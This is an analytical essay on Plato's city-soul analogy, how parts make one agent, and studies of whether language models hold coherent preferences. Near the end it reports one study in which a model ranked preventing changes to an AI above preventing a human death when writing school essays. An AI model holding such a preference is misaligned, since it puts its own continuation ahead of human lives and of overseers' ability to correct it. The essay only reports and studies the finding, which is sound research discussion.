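Plato also holds that justice has the same explanation in a city as in a person. If a city were just because its people were just, a person would be just because his parts were just, and so on down, and nobody would learn what justice was. Plato avoids this by saying what justice consists in, which is each part doing its own work under the rule of reason. Williams argues that the contradiction then appears elsewhere:

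1. A person is just when reason, helped by spirit, rules appetite in him.
2. Justice has the same explanation in a city, so in a just city a reasoning class, helped by a spirited class, rules an appetitive class.
3. By the whole-part rule, a class is appetitive because its members are, which means that appetite rules them.
4. People are not just if appetite rules them.
5. The appetitive class contains the farmers, craftsmen and traders, who are most of the population, so most people in the just city are not just.
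6. By the whole-part rule, the just city is therefore not just.

The natural reply is that workers can reason too. Williams allows that sticking to their trades and accepting their rulers, as they must, seems to take "some minimal exercise" of reason. Yu (2017) defends Plato along these lines in *Unpacking the City-Soul Analogy*, suggesting that every citizen has enough reason to do his own job, although reason is dominant only in the rulers.

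But appetite also has to stick to its own work and accept a ruler. If a worker obeys because something in him reasons, and justice has the same explanation in the soul as in the city, then appetite must obey because something in appetite reasons. Appetite would then have a reasoning part and an appetitive part, and that smaller appetite would need a reasoning part of its own. Yu replies that Plato applies the whole-part rule only to cities and their people, so we have no grounds for applying it again inside the soul. This is a fair answer to a regress that starts from the whole-part rule, but the regress about obedience starts from the claim that justice has the same explanation in city and soul, which Yu accepts.

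### The leading citizens of a democracy

Williams next considers a weaker principle, the predominant-section rule, under which a city has a quality if and only if its "leading, most influential, or predominant citizens" have it. The rule fits some of Plato's cities well. Philosophers rule the just city, so it can be just even if most of the workers aren't. Plato also says that a few tyrannical men have little influence in a law-abiding city, but that a large number can produce a tyrant.

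The weaker rule fails for democracy. The leading citizens of a democracy are the people at large, so most of them should resemble the democratic man, who drinks one day and diets the next. Yet Plato says that a democracy contains every type of person, like a cloak of many colours, so some of its citizens must be thrifty, ambitious or philosophical all their lives. Williams concludes that Plato confused a city whose people have many different characters with a city of people who each keep changing. The two are easy to confuse because, viewed as a whole, both cities show much the same variety.

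### The same structure, with no transfer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, Socrates sometimes justifies comparing city and soul by saying that whatever makes one thing just must make anything else just, and sometimes by saying that a whole gets its qualities from its parts. Many of Plato's defenders keep the first claim and drop the second.

In his 2003 book *City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, G. R. F. Ferrari says he thinks that the just city and the just soul have the same structure, but that this implies nothing about the souls of the citizens. A just city may well have just citizens, but if so, human nature or the city's laws explain why, rather than the analogy.

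Ferrari's best evidence comes from Book VIII. The rulers of a timocracy, the city that loves honour, are secretive and passionate about money, while the timocratic man despises money when he is young and openly enjoys it later. The rulers of an oligarchy include idle rich men who squander their fortunes, but the oligarchic man is a miser. In both cases the man resembles the city as a whole more than he resembles its rulers. Democracy also fits this reading. The democratic man can resemble his city even if its citizens aren't fickle, because both man and city have many elements that demand attention and no principle for ranking them.

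Singpurwalla (2007), in a review of Ferrari's *City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, objects that Ferrari can't explain why Socrates twice says that cities get their characters from their people. Socrates says it about the Thracians, and again in Book VIII when he denies that constitutions come from "oak or rock", both times to justify moving from the city to the soul. Ferrari treats the remarks as first impressions that Plato later abandons, but Plato never tells the reader so.

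Singpurwalla also points out that Socrates calls both the leading citizens and the matching individuals "honour-loving" or "money-loving". If one lover of honour could be at peace with himself and another in turmoil, Plato would lose a reason for thinking that the love of honour is bad to live by. She suggests that the differences Ferrari found may be superficial. Plato may be interested in how a man's values affect his dealings with other people when describing a citizen, and in how they affect his dealings with himself when describing an individual soul.

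Another reviewer of the book, in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (*City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, 2003), sides with Williams. The reviewer thinks Plato gets the reader to agree about Thracians and then slips in the much bolder idea of a just state in which only a minority are just.

A narrower reading of the Thracian remark would reduce the problem. Socrates uses it to show that individuals have spirit, love of learning and love of money, since cities have these traits and could only have got them from individuals. These traits are ingredients, whereas justice is a way of arranging them. A wall can be red because its bricks are red, but an arch doesn't need arched bricks. So Plato could be right about the Thracians even if a just city doesn't need just citizens. The remark about oak and rock is harder to read this way, because Socrates concludes from it that there are as many types of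 character as types of constitution, and a constitution is an arrangement.

On Ferrari's reading, Plato also has little reason to expect a city and a soul to have the same structure. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Cambridge Companion to Plato's Republic*, Norbert Blössner argues that Plato derived his types of city from his account of the soul rather than from studying real constitutions. If so, the match between the five cities and five characters is no evidence that either list is correct.

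Ford and Laurence, in *The Parts and Whole of Plato's Republic*, reverse the explanation, going from the whole to the part. A doctor might explain what health in a hand is by starting with the anatomy of the whole body, and this wouldn't be an argument by analogy. They think Socrates starts with the city for the same reason, because he regards a human being as naturally part of one. This would explain why he spends so long on details of the city, such as its children's stories, that match nothing in the soul. But this reading fits poorly with Glaucon's challenge, in which a just man's own city misjudges him and tortures him to death. Socrates has to show that this man's justice is good for him even though the city he is part of is bad.

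### Appetitive people who are just

Other defenders deny that the workers are unjust, but they then face a dilemma that Williams raised. If the rulers suppress the workers' desires, the workers seem to lack the temperance that Plato says every class shares. If the workers control their own desires, reason rules them, and it is unclear why anyone would call them appetitive. That label is already odd, because it implies that cobblers have unusually strong appetites.

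Egyed (2023) answers in *Plato's Two Republics* by distinguishing the part that predominates in a person from the part that rules. The predominant part is inborn and determines what he cares about most. The ruling part determines whether he is just, and education can change it. A trader might care more about money than about truth or honour all his life and still charge fair prices because his reason has the final say. Appetite predominates in him but doesn't rule him, so the third step of Williams's argument fails.

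This reply is the neatest because it keeps the whole-part rule. The working class is appetitive because its members are, and the city is just because its members are. The reply is less convincing as an account of what Plato believed. Egyed finds the distinction in Books II to IV, treats the books about philosopher-kings as a separate work with a different outlook, and concedes that Plato loses the distinction in Books VIII and IX. The reply also makes the workers less like appetite, since the trader restrains himself by reasoning and appetite has no reasoning part.

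Nicol, in *Plato’s City-Soul Analogy*, credits the workers with "ordinary virtue", which comes from habit rather than philosophical understanding. The city's laws would forbid art and buildings that represent a vicious or slavish character. Workers would grow up with simple and moderate pleasures, and their wilder desires would weaken from lack of exercise. Nicol thinks this holds off Williams's objection without quite refuting it. But if the workers have a lesser justice that comes from habit, then justice doesn't have the same explanation in every person, let alone in every city as well.

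Some scholars accept that the workers aren't just. John Cooper, for example, restricts justice to people who know what is best, which for Plato means philosophers. Santas (2013) objects in *Just City and Just Soul in Plato's Republic* that this undermines Plato's main argument, that people are better off being just. On Cooper's reading, most of the people to whom Plato recommends justice could never have it.

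### Three judges

The arguments over Plato's city depend on whether justice is a quality that citizens can pass on to it. Logical consistency may not pass from people to their group, though it might seem a better candidate than justice. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made famous an example in which people who are each consistent reach inconsistent conclusions as a group.

Three judges have to decide whether a builder owes his client damages. By law he owes damages if the contract was valid and he left the work unfinished, and otherwise he owes nothing.

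| | Was the contract valid? | Did he leave the work unfinished? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But if the court decides every question by majority vote, it finds that the contract was valid, that the work was unfinished and that the builder owes nothing, which contradicts the law. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

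The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the contract and the work, and then deriving the answer on damages from those votes. The builder then has to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. The court can also vote only on damages, and then he pays nothing. The same opinions produce opposite verdicts under the two procedures, so no one could work out the court's verdict from the judges' opinions alone. In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can give complete and consistent answers for every combination of consistent opinions the members might hold.

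Majority voting can do the same thing to preferences. Suppose a mind consists of three subagents that vote, and they rank three options, from best to worst, as follows: the first C, B, A; the second B, A, C; and the third A, C, B. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The mind as a whole will therefore pay to trade A for B, B for C, and C for A again, like the woman who paid a penny for each swap, although none of its subagents would do so alone.

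Wentworth's pizza committee can't be exploited this way, because any member can veto a change that would make that member worse off. If every paid swap helps somebody and no swap hurts anybody, the swaps can't end where they began. So if no member has circular preferences, a committee that requires unanimity won't have them either, but one that votes by majority may. Even the unanimous committee can't rank all four pizzas, though each of its members can.

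### Honest parts in a dishonest whole

Moral qualities can also fail to pass from parts to a whole. The pooling formula that Lee and colleagues use allows a worked example, with invented numbers. Suppose two subagents with equal weights determine what a student does about an essay. One likes Plato and the other likes Hume, and each finds copying somebody else's essay more tempting than writing about the other's favorite.

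| | Writes on Plato | Writes on Hume | Copies an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent that likes Plato | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Subagent that likes Hume | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Logarithmic pool | 14% | 14% | 72% |

Each subagent alone would write an essay on its favourite topic 60 percent of the time. When logarithmic pooling combines them, the student copies 72 percent of the time, because each subagent strongly opposes the other's favourite topic and neither opposes copying nearly as much. Neither subagent wants above all to cheat, and removing either one would make the student copy less often.

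Under linear pooling, the whole's chance of copying is an average of the subagents' chances, so it can't be higher than the most dishonest subagent's. Logarithmic pooling gives a weaker guarantee. If all the subagents think one outcome more likely than another, it is also more likely in the pool, because multiplying the probabilities preserves an order they all share. So if the whole would rather copy than write about Plato, at least one subagent must prefer that too, as the one that likes Hume does here. But copying need not be any subagent's first choice.

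### Which modern models need the transfer

Minsky's theory doesn't need the whole-part rule, and in his main argument he rejects it for intelligence. The rule also fails for correct answers in his account of the water jars, where the same three agents can lead the child to a right or wrong answer depending on which of them share a manager. The child can therefore make the mistake without any agent being faulty, and later correct it without any agent improving.

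Therapists who use Internal Family Systems also deny that a bad whole must have a bad part. In *No Bad Parts* (2021), Richard Schwartz goes further and says that nobody has bad parts. Examples like Sotala's Eric, whose protectors each made sense when they formed, show that a person with a miserable life might have no bad parts, but they can't show that this is true of everyone.

Shard theory relies on a limited version of the rule. Pope and Turner count a person as valuing doughnuts if she has a doughnut shard, much as Plato says that a city gets its spirit from spirited people. This seems reasonable for single values, which are parts of a person's character, but it doesn't work for the character as a whole. Two people with the same shards in different strengths could behave very differently, so finding a shard that favours giving wouldn't be enough to show that either was generous.

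Kulveit hopes for wholes that are kind to their parts at every level. For this, character would have to transfer in the other direction, from whole to parts, and Lee and colleagues proved that this does not happen automatically.

A hostile answer from a language model doesn't by itself show that the model contains a hostile character, any more than the copied essay shows that the student contains a cheat. People are most tempted to assume that character transfers between whole and part when a model behaves badly and somebody names the cause. Wang and colleagues had better evidence for their "toxic persona", because changing the model's activations in that direction changed its behaviour. Their experiment would have supported the same conclusion even if the model had never given a hostile answer before they intervened.

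## What makes many parts one agent?

Anyone who asks whether a whole takes its character from its parts assumes that the parts make one whole. In *On the Soul* (411b), Aristotle asks what holds the soul together if people think with one part of it and desire with another. He says it can't be the body, because the soul holds the body together, and the body decays once the soul has gone. If something else unites the parts, that thing has a better claim to be called the soul. If it has no parts of its own, there was no reason to divide the soul. If it does have parts, something must hold those together, and the same question arises about that thing, without end.

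This regress differs from the homunculus regress because it would arise even if every part were as simple as a reflex. But it assumes that parts can't hold together without some additional thing to join them. The stones of an arch hold each other up without glue, and the parts of a soul might likewise form one soul just by acting on each other in the right way.

### Earned and unearned unity

Brown tries to answer Aristotle's question on Plato's behalf. Plato says the just man harmonises his reason, spirit and appetite and so becomes one thing instead of many. Brown calls this earned unity. It is rare because it requires virtue, which Plato thinks requires a philosopher's knowledge. Brown argues that every human soul, virtuous or not, also has an unearned unity. A glutton's appetite belongs with his own reason, however much the two conflict, and not with his neighbour's.

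Plato needs unearned unity partly to explain consciousness. Socrates assumes that a person is aware of what every part of the soul thinks and feels, and Descartes wrote that he understood himself to be "something quite single and complete". If the thirsty man's reason and appetite were separate beings, one would feel the thirst and the other would refuse the drink, and nobody would feel torn. Plato also needs unearned unity to explain responsibility. People blame the same man for losing his temper and for overeating. Socrates also treats a person as one man responsible for what he does, even the tyrannical man, whose soul is at war with itself.

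Bobonich thinks the *Republic* can't supply this unity. On his reading, each part of the soul has its own beliefs and desires, and no subject above the parts has them all. Brown agrees that there is no such subject, but he thinks the three parts can together make up one subject, as planks make up a ship.

Brown takes the idea from another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that a good speech is like a living creature, whose middle and extremities suit each other and the whole. Brown generalises this to say that things make up a whole if their arrangement lets the whole do its job. A heap of planks isn't a ship, but a badly built ship is still a ship as long as it floats. The soul's job is living, which takes only a little order, while living well takes a great deal, so earned and unearned unity differ only in degree.

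Brown finds this minimal order in two regularities that Plato describes. When one desire grows stronger, the others weaken, like a stream when some of its water is diverted. The ruling part also changes what the others pursue. If spirit rules a man, his reason comes to judge that honour is good for him, and his appetite gives up pleasures that would disgrace him. Neither regularity holds between two people. A man's reason doesn't weaken because his neighbour is angry, and he won't start to value revenge unless the neighbour influences him in some ordinary way.

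Brown thinks rule works differently in cities. When the rich take over a city, the poor don't come to accept that the rich should rule. This would explain why Plato calls a divided city two cities but calls the oligarchic man only "in a way twofold".

Brown explains why a person's parts belong together better than he explains consciousness. When two departments of a company share a fixed budget, one also shrinks as the other grows, and a weak department may take up the aims of a strong one, but no single mind is aware of everything that happens in both. Brown acknowledges that his account assumes the parts of a soul share information closely and doesn't explain how they do. That sharing may matter more than either of the patterns also found in the departments. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and some patients afterwards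 found one hand undoing what the other had just done. These patients still had one body, so having one body isn't enough to make a person's actions agree.

### Who answers for what a part does?

Suppose a man's anger makes him hit somebody. Plato can't hold the combination of soul and body responsible, because the *Republic* ends with a myth in which judges punish souls that have left their bodies. Socrates also suggests that only reason survives death, which might make reason the part to blame. But reason may have opposed the blow, and Brown says blaming it would then be like blaming a bystander or even a victim.

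Brown also considers treating the soul as a group, such as a parent-teacher organisation, which is responsible for its acts because its members share an intention. But the parts of a vicious man may not share one, and people can form and dissolve at least some groups when they like. He concludes that the whole soul is responsible for what any part does, because all the parts belong to a system that tends towards agreement, and each of the others could at least have resisted more strongly.

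This conclusion fits the oligarchic man, whose reason plans how to make the money his appetite wants. It fits Leontius much less well, because his anger fought his desire to look at the corpses until it lost. His anger could have been stronger, but the same is true of a guard overpowered by robbers, and few people would blame the guard.

A better reason to blame the whole man may be that blame reaches all his parts. If Leontius's friends reproach him, his disgust may win next time, and they have no way to reproach his appetite alone. Blaming a whole city is different, because the punishment also falls on citizens who opposed the crime. Plato accepts this difference when he says that his just city, in wars with other Greeks, should target only the people who caused the war.

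The practical reason also applies to theories like Minsky's, in which no part is the real person. Suppose that Eric, whose protector makes him say yes to everyone, promises to help a friend move house. He can't get out of the promise by saying that only his protector agreed, because his friend has to deal with Eric as a whole.

### John and David order a pizza

On a common view of subagent models, several subagents count as one agent when a single utility function describes what they do together. Wentworth's committee with vetoes seemed to show that a system could avoid exploitation without meeting this condition. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdraw that argument. Another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, had persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee would make deals that would give them a single utility function.

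Wentworth and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Pizza | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David get a few chances to swap whatever pizza they have for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and those two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni.

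So before the offers begin, John promises not to block a move from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to block a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank all five pizzas, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This deal can still be bad for one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 evenings with their vetoes in place, they would have mushroom on 40, anchovy on 20 and pepperoni on 40. They would turn down an offer of anchovy on 5 of the mushroom evenings and an offer of pepperoni on all 20 anchovy evenings, and they would never get both offers on the same evening. If both gave up their vetoes, they would gain 5 anchovy evenings but lose 20, and David would be worse off.

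Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the parties draw lots when they sign. In the example, John is certain to give up his veto, while David has a one-in-four chance of giving up his. On average, 5 evenings then move from mushroom to anchovy and 5 from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy evenings stays at 20, and in effect 5 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, which both John and David prefer.

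| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Both give them up | 35 | 5 | 60 | 170 | 255 |
| John gives his up, David has a one in four chance | 35 | 20 | 45 | 185 | 225 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option, here anchovy. If there is no such trio, a utility function already fits, provided that the system doesn't swap between equally good options. Wentworth's original committee had no such trio. Its members disagreed only about pepperoni versus mushroom, so he could have given those two pizzas the same utility.

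According to this argument, subagents have a reason to keep making deals until one utility function describes them all. Wentworth and Lorell also conclude that if the traders in a market don't already act like a single agent, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

### Does the deal have to happen?

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell list. John and David must expect the same offers. If David expects far more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no odds that both would accept, although they might be able to bet against each other instead. They must also agree on how to share the gains from a deal, which people sometimes fail to do even when they would all benefit.

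John and David also consider future offers when they sign the contract, but judge each swap only by how much they would like to eat the pizza. If vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, it would make sense to accept a mushroom pizza in order to trade it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest counting what a pizza is worth in later trades. But that value falls as time runs out and changes as John and David learn what people are offering, so they would need to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

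Finally, the contract has to bind them. Once they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni, David would rather use his veto than honor the contract. A court can enforce a contract between two people, but it is unclear what would enforce one between cravings.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, rejects the argument for another reason. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks ending up with something worse than it could have had. He cares whether incomplete preferences would last because he hopes they could help developers build AI systems that people can safely shut down.

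He also objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way to choose with incomplete preferences: deciding whether to veto each swap without looking ahead. An agent that looked ahead would see that it could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, so it wouldn't settle for mushroom. It could stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni without ever needing a preference between the two.

Sami Petersen develops this idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent compares whole plans instead of single steps. He derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable. Wentworth replied that such an agent in effect completes its preferences at the start, when it settles on a plan. He also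 suspected that the counterexamples work only because they allow so few trades. Petersen answered that his results hold for any number of choices and options.

Thornley and Petersen seem right that an agent can avoid waste without ranking everything, so a system doesn't need a utility function to count as one agent. But they start with an agent that can already compare plans and follow one. John and David have to develop that ability together, which means each must sometimes let a shared plan override his veto.

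In Brown's terms, this is earned unity, because it comes from agreement. John and David now have one policy about pizza, but they still have two separate streams of consciousness. The agreement also affects who is responsible. Either of them could veto any swap before they signed, but now John shares the blame for an anchovy pizza because he agreed not to stop it.

### Do language models have one set of preferences?

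Researchers can measure how closely a language model's choices fit a single utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome that could vary from one answer to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μx and a variance of σx², the chance that the model picks x over y is

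P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent for a model choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the activations of larger models. Because they sampled the answers independently, the consistency shows that separate runs of one model draw on much the same ranking.

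This doesn't show that the model has no parts, since John and David would also choose consistently after signing their contract. It also doesn't show that the model's preferences are complete, because the model wasn't free to refuse both options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count it as a 50-50 choice, but a committee with conflicting vetoes might answer the same way. Slightly improving one option could help distinguish the two. An indifferent chooser should then prefer the improved option, while a committee might still be deadlocked.

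A consistent ranking may also have a limited effect on behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which museum painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models. The utilities correctly predicted about 94 percent of choices left out of the fitting, but the study still found a gap between them and the models' behaviour.

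Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 statements of the same kind and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. An invented example is a series about a polluted river, running from a slight improvement to a complete clean-up. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model has coherent values, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

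On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step series passed. But when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, larger models didn't reliably do better, but letting the models reason before answering helped.

| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
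| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a series fails if a better version wins even one fewer of its 20 comparisons than a worse one. A version's desirability still helped predict the models' choices for about 95 percent of the statements. So the models weren't choosing at random, but a single ranking describes their choices less exactly than the earlier results suggested.

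Language models' rankings of outcomes also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, presented either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

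In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post. This is roughly what shard theory would predict if different tasks activate different values. A single writer who adapts to an audience would also be expected to show this pattern. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what people want to read.

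Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found that no single utility function fitted six models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. But those models were estimating what another person would want, so they could be inconsistent because they estimate badly, even if their own preferences were unified.

### Different mistakes each time

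A system might have consistent preferences and still fail to act on them during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They ran models from 2025 at least 30 times on most questions and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

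Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its incoherence is 0.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as inconsistent.

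The measure can be misleading for programming tasks, which Hägele and colleagues scored by whether the code passed each of a set of tests. If a model passes a test on 6 attempts out of 10, its error is 0.4, with 0.16 from bias and 0.24 from variance, so its incoherence is 60 percent. If it passes only once in ten attempts, its error is 0.9, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 10 percent. For a single test, incoherence always equals the success rate, so a model can become more incoherent by failing less often. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, and the longer attempts were more incoherent even though the average scores were similar.

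Combining several of a model's attempts can make it more coherent. In one experiment, averaging the probabilities that OpenAI's o4-mini gave to each answer reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging ten attempts left about a tenth of it. In this case, many runs together behaved more like one steady agent than any single run did. But the method works only if a system can compare its attempts before acting, so it can't help once an agent has, for example, sent an email.

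Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their measure needs a correct answer, so it is of little use for tasks where the goal itself is open. High variance also doesn't show that a model contains competing parts. An archer with one target and an unsteady hand will scatter arrows widely, and so will two archers who share a bow and aim at different targets. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to check whether the arrows form two clusters. Likewise, if a model's failed attempts fell into a few groups, each serving a different goal, that would be some evidence of conflict between its parts.

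## Which part should rule, and does good order make a mind good?

A mind can act as one agent and still have a bad ruler. A single monstrous passion rules Plato's tyrannical man, and Plato thinks nobody lives worse. So Plato has to explain why reason in particular should rule. He also has the harder task of explaining why someone ruled by reason will treat other people well.

### The case for reason

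In Book IV, Plato argues that reason should rule because it is wise and plans for the whole soul. Spirit and appetite pursue their own ends without considering the rest.

In Book IX, Plato adds that spirit and appetite also do better under reason. When the whole soul follows reason, he says, each part enjoys its own pleasures, and the best and truest ones it can have. When spirit or appetite takes over, it misses its own proper pleasure and forces the other parts to pursue pleasures that are alien to them. In the oligarchic man, for example, reason would enjoy learning and spirit would enjoy honour, but both have to settle for money. Even his appetite does badly, because he denies himself most of what the money could buy.

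Reason has a desire of its own, the love of wisdom, so it has a stake in the disputes it is supposed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey replies that people want what is really good for them, not just what seems good, and that reason needs wisdom to tell the difference. This explains why reason should want to know what is good for the soul, but not why appetite should be content when a philosopher spends his time studying geometry.

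The meaning of "rule" is also unclear. Klosko (1988), in *The "Rule" of Reason in Plato's Psychology*, finds two meanings in the *Republic*. One part rules another directly when they want incompatible things and the person does what the first part wants. A part rules normatively when the person regularly puts its values first. When the thirsty man refuses to drink, his reason rules directly, whatever larger purpose the refusal serves.

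The distinction explains how reason can be appetite's slave in the oligarchic man and still control what he does. Appetite rules him normatively, since it sets the goal of getting rich. Reason rules him directly, since it works out a plan and suppresses any urge to spend. If he gives in to some extravagance, that urge rules directly until reason restores the plan. Klosko thinks reason rules directly in almost everyone, because nobody can pursue a long-term goal without it. If so, self-control is not evidence of justice, because a miser may have as much of it as a philosopher.

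Klosko also says that a part rules "holistically" if it looks after the legitimate interests of every part, and "factiously" if it favours its own. He thinks that reason can still rule holistically in people who will never love wisdom as philosophers do, and that this is the lesser virtue open to most citizens of Plato's city.

### Persuasion and fear

Plato's description of the oligarchic man also shows what is wrong with ruling by force. The man has a reputation for honesty in ordinary business because something better in him holds down his bad desires. But it does so by fear instead of persuasion, since he is afraid of losing the rest of his property. Plato says the bad desires show when the man becomes the guardian of an orphan, or gets some other chance to cheat without being punished.

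Like the ring that made its wearer invisible, though on a smaller scale, guardianship lets the man do wrong with little risk of punishment. A small child can't take her guardian to court, so fear no longer restrains his desires. If he had persuaded them, he should behave the same way whether or not he could be punished. Plato allows that the man's better desires usually win and that he is more respectable than many people, but says he is at odds with himself and lacks real virtue.

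Persuasion works only if appetite can understand something, and Bobonich argues that it can, because it has some conception of its own good. But even Plato's just man doesn't rely on persuasion alone. The inner man also has to check the wild growths of the many-headed beast, as a farmer checks weeds, and that takes force. Plato also says that everyone has lawless desires, which the laws and the better desires control with reason's help. The just man therefore uses some force too, but he needs less of it and uses it for the good of the whole soul.

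Plato thinks that a person whose reason is too weak to rule should be the slave of someone whose reason is strong. He says that everyone is better off ruled by divine intelligence, preferably their own but otherwise imposed from outside, and that this is the purpose of law. He insists that such rule benefits the person ruled. Thrasymachus, who argues in Book I that rulers govern for their own advantage, would reply that every ruler says this. Plato's argument has the same weakness for the city and the soul, because in both the ruler decides what is good for the ruled.

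### Sachs's objection

Even if reason should rule, Plato may not have answered the question that Glaucon and Adeimantus asked. The philosopher David Sachs made this objection in 1963. Penner, in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by ‘Justice’*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Thrasymachus, Glaucon and Adeimantus want to know whether ordinary justice makes people happier. Ordinary justice means not doing certain kinds of thing, such as stealing or breaking promises.
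2. Plato defines justice as good order among the parts of the soul.
3. He argues that people with well-ordered souls are happier than people with disordered ones, whatever the second group gets away with.
4. This answers the original question only if inner order and ordinary justice go together.
5. Plato doesn't show that they do.
6. So his conclusion is irrelevant to the question.

*Minding the Gap* (2005) states the two links Plato needs. Anyone with inner justice must also have ordinary justice, and vice versa. Without the first link, a thief might have a well-ordered soul, and Plato would have proved that the thief is happy. Without the second, an honest woman might have a disordered soul, and her honesty would have done her no good.

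Plato does discuss the first link, at 442e–443b, where Socrates checks his definition against what he calls commonplace tests. Socrates says the just man won't steal, break an oath, commit adultery, or neglect his parents or the gods, because each part of him does its own work. But he doesn't argue for this. He asks who would be less likely to do such things, and Glaucon says nobody would be.

### Does Plato need both links?

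The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey argues Plato doesn't need the second link in this form. People often do the right thing for the wrong reasons, as the oligarchic man does in business, so it would be strange to claim that everyone who behaves honestly has a just soul. Plato only needs to give people who aren't yet just a reason to act justly. He says just acts produce justice in the soul, as healthy things produce health in the body.

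Plato uses the same idea against theft in Book IX. No one would think he had profited by selling his son or daughter to cruel masters for gold. Plato argues that a man who takes gold unjustly does something worse, because he enslaves the best part of himself to the worst. On this account, theft harms the thief even if nobody finds out. This is plausible for someone who steals often and learns to enjoy it, but a single coolly planned theft might barely change the balance of the thief's soul.

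The first link is harder to do without. The survey divides it into two claims: that people with just souls refrain from wrongdoing, and that they also do what justice requires, such as respecting their parents and contributing to the city. The first claim has some appeal, since people often steal out of greed, and someone with moderate desires has less reason to. But the survey treats it as a bold empirical hypothesis that would take "an army of psychologists" to test. Plato gives even less support to the second claim. A calm man with few desires might never rob anyone and still do nothing for his elderly parents.

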